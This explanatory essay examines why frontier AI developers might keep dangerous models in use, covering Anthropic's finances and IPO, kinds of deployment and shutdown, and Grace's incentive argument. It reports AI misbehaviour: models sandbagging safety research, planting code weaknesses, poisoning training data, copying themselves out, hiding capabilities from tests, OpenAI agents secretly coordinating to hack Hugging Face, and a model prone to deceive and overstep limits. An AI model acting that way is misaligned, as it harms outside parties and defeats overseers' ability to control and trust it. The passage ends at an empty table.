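# Why developers keep powerful AI systems in use despite safety concerns, and how frontier models are sold to armed forces

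## What frontier developers sell and what it means to stop a system

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that train these models, called developers, sell access to the public, to businesses and, increasingly, to governments and armed forces. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini and xAI makes Grok. Chinese companies are some months behind. Several of these developers also warn that their own products could become dangerous, which raises the practical question of what a developer would do if it decided that a system it was already using and selling had become dangerous.

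Physically, a model is a very large file of numbers, its weights. The developer sets those numbers in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of text and code; in post-training, the developer shapes the result into an assistant with particular habits and limits. The finished model can answer questions and write software, and it can work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with little supervision. The weights usually stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, so customers send in requests and get output back without ever holding the file. That arrangement is what lets a developer switch a model off. (Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies.)

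### How the money comes in

The most familiar source of income is subscriptions, where a person or an office pays monthly for a chat assistant or a coding tool. Companies that want a model inside their own software pay by usage through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Developers measure usage in tokens, fragments of text about the size of a short word. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an account of Anthropic's June 2026 launch of the model Claude Fable 5, the model cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. At those prices, submitting a 50,000-token document and getting back a 2,000-token summary costs 60 cents, a trivial amount that adds up when thousands of agents read and write all day.

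The small charges have added up quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier, according to the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 for its initial public offering (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). The money came from metered use and subscriptions, with none from advertising. Amazon and Google, which both own stakes in Anthropic, also resell its models through their cloud services. OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

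Anthropic and OpenAI both now earn more from businesses than from individuals. An interviewee in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said that business customers bring in more than half of Anthropic's revenue and that Claude Code, its coding agent, is the biggest source of growth. Writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) reported in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for OpenAI on 4 November.

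Governments buy the same models, sometimes through a cloud service that a supplier has built for them and sometimes under their own contracts. *Meet the father of Claude*, inter.capital's profile for investors, ranks government work behind software engineering among the uses of Anthropic's models. Revenue is a poor measure of a government's importance as a customer, though, because a government can also regulate or blacklist its supplier. Anthropic listed its conflict with the Trump administration among the risks for investors in its prospectus, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026).

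### Public, government and internal deployment

Deploying a model means putting it to use, though in everyday speech the word suggests a product launch. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, compares definitions of deployment. Most of them can cover more than public or commercial release, and some expressly include a company's own use.

Public deployment means that anyone who signs up or pays, including businesses, can use the model. Government deployment means that a public authority uses it, perhaps in a version or on a network that nobody else has. Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff use it, and outsiders know least about this kind. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) distinguishes models that staff use before the public does from models that never leave the company. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used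 internally before release.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. They have a commercial reason to do so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as a plan built around using AI to make better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On that reading, the copy of a model used internally may be the hardest one for a developer to give up, even though it brings in no money from customers.

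Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic finished in early 2026, shows that a developer can use a model widely without releasing it to the public. The model was strikingly good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Early signs during training worried Anthropic enough that it held a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use the model widely. Staff use began on 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks. The card, dated 7 April, also announced that Anthropic would not make the model generally available. A limited set of partners that maintain important software got access, and only for defensive security work.

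Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, described the model as "used heavily within Anthropic", although someone following the news that month could easily have concluded that the company was keeping it out of use. Staff used it to write code and generate data, and in research, model training, security and safeguards work, sometimes without a person closely involved. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it did have the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that the company's risk assessment considers.

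Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is a model of the same class, with safeguards against hacking and against sensitive questions in biology. Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic said it would deploy that version in collaboration with the US government, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

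### What "dangerous" covers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), distinguishes two safety concerns. People could misuse a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and developers could lose control of a model.

In cases of misuse, the model does what a customer with bad intentions, or a thief who has stolen access, asks of it. Loss of control can happen without any such person, when the model acts against its instructions or against what its developer plainly wanted. Researchers call such a model misaligned. The cause need not be anything like malice. Anthropic's assessors found that Mythos Preview would sometimes take worrying steps to get around obstacles to finishing a task, and they judged the overall risk from such behaviour "very low, but higher than for previous models".

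Keeping a model from the public considerably reduces misuse, since fewer people can attempt it, but does little to protect against a misaligned model that the developer's own staff rely on. Anthropic examined six ways in which Mythos Preview could do serious damage, all of which could happen without any outside customers. They include holding back effort on safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of later models and copying itself out of the company.

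The same assessment leaves out honest mistakes, which matter a great deal when the customer is an army.

### Rules for the developer and rules for the customer

Developers publish safety frameworks and usage policies, which readers often confuse. A safety framework sets rules for the developer, specifying which dangers call for which safeguards or for a pause. A usage policy states what customers may not do with the model and what extra conditions apply to high-risk uses.

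Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is now in its third version. Under it, the company regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must publicly explain how that changes the analysis. One of the framework's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached that threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

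The usage policy also applied to Mythos Preview, even though the partners had already agreed to use it only for defence. A customer who breaks such a policy can lose access. But a usage policy sets rules for people, so it does not constrain a model that acts against its instructions.

Neither document sets the limit on what a developer can do. Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview, and stated in a footnote to the system card that its framework had not required it to. Developers can also change these rules, since they write them themselves.

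### Six steps that people call shutting down

A developer worried about a model can take a range of measures, and "shutting down" can refer to nearly all of them. They are listed here from mildest to most drastic.

| Step | Public use | Government use | Use by the developer's staff | Training of the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | Continues, minus some requests | Continues, sometimes with fewer limits | Continues | Continues |
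| Restrict access | Ends for most people | May continue | Continues | Continues |
| Delay a release | Older models only | Older models, unless the government has early access | Often includes the new model already | Continues |
| Pause training | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops for a time |
| Withdraw a deployed model | Ends for that model | Ends only if the withdrawal covers it | Ends only if the withdrawal covers it | Continues |
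| Close the company | Ends | Ends, unless the government can run a copy itself | Ends | Ends there, continues at rivals |

Safeguards include filters that block certain requests or answers and training that teaches a model to decline such requests. Adding safeguards is the easiest step for a developer to take because the product stays on sale. The developer can also easily undo this step for a chosen customer, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

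A developer that restricts access to a model almost always keeps its own access. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources. According to a summary of that report in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), staff at the two companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited set of customers, or stop training more powerful models. Some of Mills's sources also described systems that are hard to contain even during internal testing. If they are right, a model kept for internal use would still be running where the problem arose.

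Developers can delay their own staff's use of a model as well as customers' use, though staff seldom wait long. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview delayed staff use. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since announced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The wait applies only to that research.

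Pausing training affects only models that do not exist yet. A company that pauses can keep selling its existing models, and the pause does not reduce any danger those models pose. People use the terms especially loosely here. Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic had "delayed" the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) called this a pause in a LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In his essay, Amodei described stopping or pausing AI development as "infeasible and undesirable" and argued instead for pacing, meaning deliberately slower development that gives safety work time to keep up. The two accounts are compatible because one company can pause a training run while AI development as a whole continues.

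Withdrawal means ending access to a model that people already use. It is complete only when the public, governments and the developer's own staff have all lost access. A company could announce that it had withdrawn a model from the public while governments and its staff kept using it. Even after a complete withdrawal, the weights still exist and the developer can bring the model back. Closing the company goes furthest, but it does not by itself destroy the weights, which are valuable property that somebody might buy. Competitors' models would also stay on the market.

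Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That could mean anything from halting training while still selling every current product to closing the company. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect that no developer would go far beyond the first of these, because investors, rivals and governments all make stopping hard. Would a developer keep its own system in use after finding it dangerous? And who can still withdraw the system once a government depends on it?

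## The argument that a dangerous system would stay in use

People who expect a developer to keep a dangerous system in use give some mix of five reasons. Together these make up the incentive argument:

1. Stopping costs the developer a great deal.
2. The evidence that a system is dangerous will be uncertain.
3. Most of the harm would fall on people other than those who decide.
4. If one developer stopped, rivals would fill the gap.
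5. Governments want the systems, and can reward a developer that supplies them or punish one that doesn't.

Conclusion: a developer that found its deployed system dangerous would be unlikely to withdraw it.

The conclusion requires premise 1 but not all of the other four. A developer that would lose nothing by stopping would have reason to stop at the slightest suspicion of danger. But the prospect of a large loss isn't enough by itself to keep a system in use. Developers would presumably accept almost any loss to avoid a catastrophe if they were certain it would happen, expected to suffer it themselves and knew that nobody else would build the same system. Premises 2, 3 and 4 each remove one of those conditions, and any one of them may be enough alongside premise 1 if it holds strongly. Premise 5 reinforces premise 1 by adding to what a developer would lose by stopping, but the argument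 works without it.

The argument assumes that the people in charge weigh what they would lose by stopping against what stopping would achieve. It does not apply to someone who would refuse to risk strangers' lives no matter what they stood to lose.

"Unlikely" describes the usual case under present incentives. It can fairly be read to mean that developers would fully withdraw fewer than half of the deployed systems they found dangerous. Milder steps, such as adding filters or delaying the next release, fit the argument, and a single complete withdrawal wouldn't refute it.

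### A 1% chance against a career

The researcher Katja Grace gave a short early statement of the argument in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written a few months before ChatGPT came out. She argued that people with normal values can still have reason to deploy AI systems that threaten to wipe out humanity, because they enjoy the benefits themselves and share the risk with everybody else. She was answering the view that hardly anyone would want to deploy such systems. She thought that knowledge of the danger was unlikely to reliably eliminate the economic incentives, but she did not claim that every developer would give in to them.

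In one of her examples, a person can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. The person believes that such systems are gradually taking power away from humanity and is bothered by this, but hiring the AI once would add very little to the problem and save $9,900.

Her other example is closer to a developer's position. Somebody must either deploy the largest model so far or try to call off the project. This person thinks that models will become a threat to humanity at some scale, doesn't know which, and sees a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. They care a lot about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as they care about their career. Calling off the project would badly damage their career and save, in expectation, only 1% of humanity's future, so they have reason to deploy.

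Grace made the point in prose. The following rule is a formalisation of it, and the symbols aren't hers. Stop only if

p × V × (1 − s) > c

where p is the chance that this model is the dangerous one, V is the value that the person places on avoiding catastrophe, s is the chance that someone else deploys such a system anyway, and c is the personal cost of stopping. The factor 1 − s covers the second half of her argument, which is about coordination. People who would never have deployed a dangerous system as the only decision-maker may do so if they expect others to deploy one regardless.

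If everything is measured in careers, c = 1. With p = 0.01 and V = 10, the upper limit in Grace's example, stopping is worth 0.01 × 10 × 1 = 0.1 careers if nobody else would deploy (s = 0). If there is an 80% chance that somebody else would (s = 0.8), it is worth 0.01 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.02 careers. Both values are less than c, so the person carries on in either case. Stopping becomes the better choice when p is above c / (V × (1 − s)), which is 10% for s = 0 and 50% for s = 0.8.

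| Chance that someone else deploys (s) | Value of stopping at p = 1% | p at which the decision flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 careers | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 careers | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.02 careers | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 careers | 100% |

Above s = 0.9, even certainty wouldn't make this person stop. So if stopping would mean a large loss and rivals are determined, the argument can hold without its other premises. The example also depends less on selfishness than it appears to. With p = 1% and no rivals, someone who valued humanity's future at fifty careers would still deploy.

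The rule can go badly wrong for anyone who applies it to one model at a time. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a Faust parameter, the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against accepting that much risk anew with every release, because the risks accumulate. If they are independent, extinction is likelier than survival after 35 releases at 2% each. The same problem arises with Grace's numbers. Eleven models at 1% each add up to a risk of just over 10%, so a person with no rivals would stop if they faced all eleven as a single choice, but would deploy every one if they decided on each separately.

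### Why the warning would be uncertain

A developer learns most of what it knows about a new model's dangers by testing it before release. Häggström thinks these tests can't settle whether a model is safe. No finite set of tests covers everything users will ask of a model, and people kept discovering new abilities in frontier models for months after GPT-4 came out in 2023. A model able to recognise a test could also hide what it can do. A reassuring result can then be trusted only if the model is honest, which is part of what the testers wanted to find out. Staff also have to run a model to test it, so some exposure to its dangers comes before any result.

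OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that the question needed more research. Häggström compares this with a study by three physicists, before the first atomic test, of whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". Both times, the people in charge went ahead and the feared disaster didn't happen. Outcomes like these make the next uncertain warning easier to discount, even though they don't show that the decisions to go ahead were sound.

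Well-informed people's estimates of the danger differ widely and often concern different risks. Häggström reports that in 2023 Amodei put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and Häggström's own estimate is also in double digits. Those figures are for AI development as a whole. Someone could accept them and still think, like the person in Grace's example, that the particular model they are working on has a 1 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. A developer can therefore be sincere both in warning the world about AI and in releasing its next model.

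Changing that person's mind takes strong evidence. To raise their estimate from 1% to 10%, an observation has to be 11 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. To raise it to 50%, the level at which the decision changes when s = 0.8, the observation has to be 99 times as likely. A poor score on a test that safe models also sometimes fail is much weaker evidence than that.

Warnings from insiders can be even harder to act on. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objected that Coxon gave no proof and pointed to no project that anyone could shut down. This seems a fair complaint about the warning's usefulness, because a general alarm about the industry doesn't identify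 a particular system to withdraw or give a reason for singling it out.

Better institutions would help, but probably wouldn't remove the disagreement. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) supports giving governments the power to block dangerous models, but still expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

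Häggström argues that doubt should count against deployment. Since nobody knows in advance which model will be the truly dangerous one, he thinks the sane course is to assume that it is the present one and make developers demonstrate that the risk is small. Premise 2 therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Doubt helps to keep a system in use as long as the developer may use it until somebody shows that it's dangerous, but would keep it out of use if the developer first had to show that it was safe.

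### Who would bear the harm

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality, and premise 3 is a claim about an unusually large one. Häggström gives the example of a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two family members. Anyone would refuse. The example is not a pure externality, though, because the driver asks the passenger first and is also at risk.

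Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of an AI system killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He doesn't rest his case on that figure, because multiplying very small probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known paradoxes. At Grace's 1%, the probability is no longer tiny, and the same calculation gives 80 million expected deaths. Her project leader gives all of this less weight than ten careers. Most people whose lives were at stake would choose a much larger V, but they don't make the decision.

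Häggström doubts that a developer could get informed consent to a risk from a whole society, as doctors must from patients. If every person had a veto, no large project could go ahead, and under any weaker rule, some people would bear a risk they had rejected. Häggström would accept collective consent through elections in which voters understood the issue, but sees nothing like that today.

AI Impacts listed several reasons to expect that individuals would often find the risk worth taking. People commonly care less about strangers in the future than about themselves now, and many say that the long-run survival of humanity doesn't matter to them for its own sake. In many scenarios, the catastrophe would also come decades after the decisions that caused it. That last reason has weakened the most over time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months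 a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Harm that soon would affect the developer's own customers and reputation, and very likely its computers. Premise 3 is therefore weaker for a near disaster than for a remote one, although most of the victims would still be other people.

### Developers would die too

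A system that might kill everyone also endangers its makers, which might seem to give them enough reason to stop. Grace (2022) made this point in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, four months after her first statement. She argued against the common picture of an arms race, in which each side must build because the other will. In her view, a rival's willingness to build the system is no reason to build it first if doing so means near-certain death for everyone.

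But few people are that pessimistic, as she acknowledged. Suppose the project leader values their own life at 20 careers, which raises V to 30. The decision then flips at a risk of 3.3% without rivals and about 17% when s = 0.8. The objection lowers the thresholds considerably, but a 1% risk is still below both.

Some developers also believe that AI will save lives, perhaps their own. One motive Grace had come across was the fear of dying just before advanced AI made long and healthy lives possible. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For somebody who thinks this way, stopping would mean losing more than money and standing, and c goes up along with V.

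### An unsafe product doesn't sell

Another objection is that a dangerous system would lose its customers before anyone had to act against their own interests to withdraw it. Businesses don't want a model that leaks their files or lies about having finished a job, and a developer known to be selling something with a real chance of causing a catastrophe could expect the government to intervene.

There is some evidence that good practices at one company put pressure on the others, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he has seen those companies take more interest in the practice after a few candidates have done so. But he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", so Anthropic, which relies most openly on this mechanism, doesn't regard it as sufficient.

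Its limit is that customers pay for the kinds of safety they can observe. They notice when an assistant deletes their data, but probably not when it behaves well for them while quietly weakening its developer's safety research. A model that only the developer's staff use has no customers to lose. A system can also serve its buyer very well while harming other people. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI that single-mindedly maximises coal mining. The mining company profits for years before the system has enough resources and control to threaten everyone, including the company.

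A broader form of this objection is that societies often hold back valuable technologies. Grace lists human cloning, nuclear energy and some genetic research, as well as vaccines against strep A bacteria, which US regulators kept out of human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. The examples refute the idea that a profitable technology always gets built. But the restraint came mostly from regulators, lawmakers, scientific communities and public opinion, and in none of these cases did a company withdraw its own best-selling product.

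### A company that closes and says why

The rule treats s as fixed, but a developer's own decision could change it. The case for a company closing itself rests on that possibility. On 15 June 2026, six days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the forum writer MichaelDickens (2026), in *A frontier AI company should shut down*, urged any one frontier company to close and announce that it didn't know how to make powerful AI safe and didn't want to be responsible for killing everyone.

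MichaelDickens wrote the essay as a reply to developers who say that stopping is pointless because someone else would build the same thing. He argues that if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gave up its business because of the danger, governments would have to take that danger seriously, and rivals that say they'd prefer to slow down would see that coordination might be possible. He says a closure would "probably not" lead to cooperation among companies or to sane regulation, but he thinks it has a better chance than racing ahead with some safety research on the side.

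A company that closed could no longer study the safety of its own new models, but he thinks such research is doing little to reduce the risk anyway. Instead of closing, it could spend its whole budget on safety research and coordination until the money ran out. He believes closing would be legal for Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation, but is less sure about OpenAI. He thinks the fear that investors would sue is about the worst possible excuse for risking everyone's life.

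Readers on the forum LessWrong, replying to *A frontier AI company should shut down*, doubted that people would take a shutdown announcement as intended. Many might decide that the company was making excuses for losing the race. A less scrupulous competitor could advertise that AI had become powerful enough to frighten a rival out of business, and that its own version was safe. Other companies might hire the staff, and the government might demand the model weights. One reader asked whether any tobacco company had ever closed once everyone knew that smoking was harmful, and nobody gave an example. Others proposed milder versions, such as selling the existing models but training no bigger ones, which would be easier but would leave those models in use. MichaelDickens, who wrote the essay, saw only a minimal chance that a company would close, and said he wrote it because somebody should state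 what ought to happen.

The disagreement is about whether a closure would lower or raise s in the rule. If it lowered s from 0.8 to 0.5, stopping would make sense once the chance of danger reached 20%, rather than 50%. If customers and researchers moved to a competitor that then sped up, s would rise and the closure would achieve little.

Many founders would add that their rivals are more dangerous than they are. If a rival's system is r times as likely to cause a catastrophe, the factor 1 − s becomes 1 − s × r, which is zero when s = 0.8 and r = 1.25. A developer that thinks its rivals are a quarter more dangerous than itself would then see nothing to gain from stopping, however dangerous its own system is. Developers can't all be right about this, but the belief recurs in the industry's history. By Häggström's account, OpenAI was founded partly out of distrust of DeepMind, now Google's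 AI laboratory, and distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI.

The limited evidence suggests that s can change, though perhaps not by much. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of some of the largest AI companies joined Amodei's call for slower development. However, a company gives up much less by calling for a slowdown than by slowing down alone. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So if one company closed, others would probably match its best system within a year unless its example changed their plans. Lifland thinks a pause in AI research and development could influence states in this way, by showing China that the United States was serious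 before the two negotiated a slowdown. Such a pause is more promising than one company closing alone, but it depends on far more than one company's decision.

### An open hack and a bad test result

Two events in 2026 illustrate the premises. In one, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate and coordinate, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Investigators from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, worked on site at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents organised the attack, which lasted several days, on a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

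An open act of harm like this removes much of the uncertainty in premise 2, since the agents had already attacked an outside company. The harm fell on others, as expected under premise 3, but everyone could identify the victim. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Lieu cited the incident as one reason for it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill would require large developers to be able to shut off a model or its customers' access on request or in a crisis. Such a law could reduce s because it would also apply to rivals.

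Even so, people could disagree about what the hack implied. Amodei pointed out that it was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal and it looked like one company's failure. But he took it as a warning that more capable agents with similar flaws could do catastrophic damage, and he urged every developer to act as if it had happened to them. He proposed pacing, which he said didn't mean halting training or technical progress. Although he was one of the people most alarmed by the incident, he didn't call for withdrawal, much as one would expect from the incentive argument.

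The other event seems to contradict the argument, because a developer held back a product because of test scores alone, without any catastrophe or public victim. In late September, OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was more prone than earlier ones to deceive and to overstep its limits in pursuit of a task. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits the company for a decision it seems to have made on its own, but argues that no private company should be making that decision.

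The difference is that c was lower for GPT-6.1 Astra. The public had never had the model, so no customer had to give it up, and OpenAI could keep selling its older models. Suppose that cancelling one launch costs a hundredth as much as ending the whole project, so that c = 0.01. With V = 10 and s = 0.8, stopping then becomes the better choice at a 0.5% chance of danger instead of 50%, so even the 1% in Grace's example is reason enough to stop. A deceptive model would probably also have annoyed paying customers, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to cancel the launch as well as a safety one. If a model that businesses and governments already relied on had received the same scores, OpenAI would have faced the full cost of withdrawing it, with only a test result to justify the decision.

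## How investment and revenue raise the cost of stopping

A developer that withdraws a model from paying customers loses sales immediately but still has to pay most of its expenses. The financial harm depends on what the company has committed to pay, what its investors expect and how many customers will accept an older model. Anthropic is the easiest developer to examine because it had to publish much of this information before it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

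### Money spent and money promised

A developer deciding whether to keep a model on sale should consider the income it can still bring in, not the money already spent on it. If the model cost $5 billion to train, that money is gone whatever the developer decides. Managers often count past spending anyway, a mistake economists call the sunk-cost fallacy. Anthropic has sunk surprisingly little. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the time it filed its prospectus and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June.

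In its amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The $895.4 billion excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*).

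Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. Usage-based sales supplied 80% of revenue in the first half of the year, and many customers have made no long-term commitment. But a single equipment lease commits the company to $125.2 billion in rent over five years (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). That averages $25 billion a year, more than a third of annualized third-quarter revenue. Some contracts are easier to leave, such as those with SpaceX, which require only 90 days' notice (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*).

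Fixed bills can push a company to keep selling a model because it may not survive if it can't pay them. The amount owed is no better a reason in itself than money already spent, since it is the same whether or not the company sells the model. Some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), missing certain obligations could put the company in default on other agreements, bring forward its debt repayments and endanger its access to computers.

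A short withdrawal wouldn't bring Anthropic close to that point. Its June holdings plus the proceeds of the share sale come to about $249 billion, before fees and spending since then. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $15.5 billion, excluding a $2 billion non-cash charge. At that rate, it could operate for roughly four years with no revenue. The actual time is shorter because spending is rising and the estimate excludes debt repayments and equipment purchases, but Anthropic could still last for years.

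Anthropic's commitments exceed that $249 billion by about $650 billion, which it will have to earn or raise over the longer term. Doing either becomes harder if customers and investors expect it to take its best products off the market.

The companies that build the data centres have promised even more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. For 2026 alone, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

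These sums overlap with the developers' own, so adding them together would count some money twice. For example, Google expects to receive the roughly $121.3 billion that Anthropic has committed to its cloud service, and it needs such income to pay for its buildings and chips. If Anthropic stopped, Google would have to find other customers for them.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its offering at $83 each, for about $81 billion. The banks running the sale then exercised their option to buy another 147 million, bringing the total to $93.5 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Those shares have no voting rights, but they give Google a second reason to want Anthropic to keep growing.

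The risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus don't seem to have put buyers off. The prospectus included about 94 pages of risks. One was that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Two days before trading began, the company still planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It then sold more shares at a higher price. At the end of the first day, Anthropic's market value was roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

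That is about 26 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Investors pay that much only if they expect revenue to grow enormously, so news that lowers their expectations can cost shareholders far more than the sales lost in any one month.

Anthropic told these investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that capabilities may advance faster than the accompanying safety measures. Rijo found a new warning in the November amendment that Anthropic may "imminently" meet its safety framework's definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress. In April, the company had judged that Claude Mythos Preview did not reach that threshold. Mowshowitz thinks that the original filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow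 down unless the whole industry does.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That wording does not rank the three, so the law would probably let a board either withdraw a profitable model on safety grounds or keep it on sale.

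Delaware law also requires Anthropic to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that these reports describe effort rather than results, and that the prospectus counts harm to others only where it might cost Anthropic money. He proposes a separate public risk statement to cover the other harms.

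Ordinary shareholders couldn't vote out a board that withdrew a model. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single share, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Investors can still sell their shares, and if that lowers the share price, raising the missing $650 billion becomes more expensive.

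The first test came on 30 November, eleven days after trading began, when Anthropic announced its pretraining delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reported that the shares stood about 45% above the offer price on 4 December. This is evidence against the expectation that investors would punish even a mild safety measure, although many other things move a newly listed share and the delay took nothing away from any customer.

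*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critic's essay, takes a bleaker view of the company's record. In September 2023, when investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion, it promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with published goals and grades its own progress against them. By November of that year, the company was worth more than 400 times its 2023 valuation. The timing fits the incentive argument but doesn't show that money was the reason.

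### The price of withdrawing a leading model

Suppose that a developer withdraws its leading model for d days and that a share k of its annual revenue R continues, because some customers accept an older model and others were using one already. It loses

loss = (1 − k) × R × d/365

Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue gives R = $67.8 billion.

| Share of revenue kept (k) | 30 days | 90 days | One year |
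|---|---|---|---|
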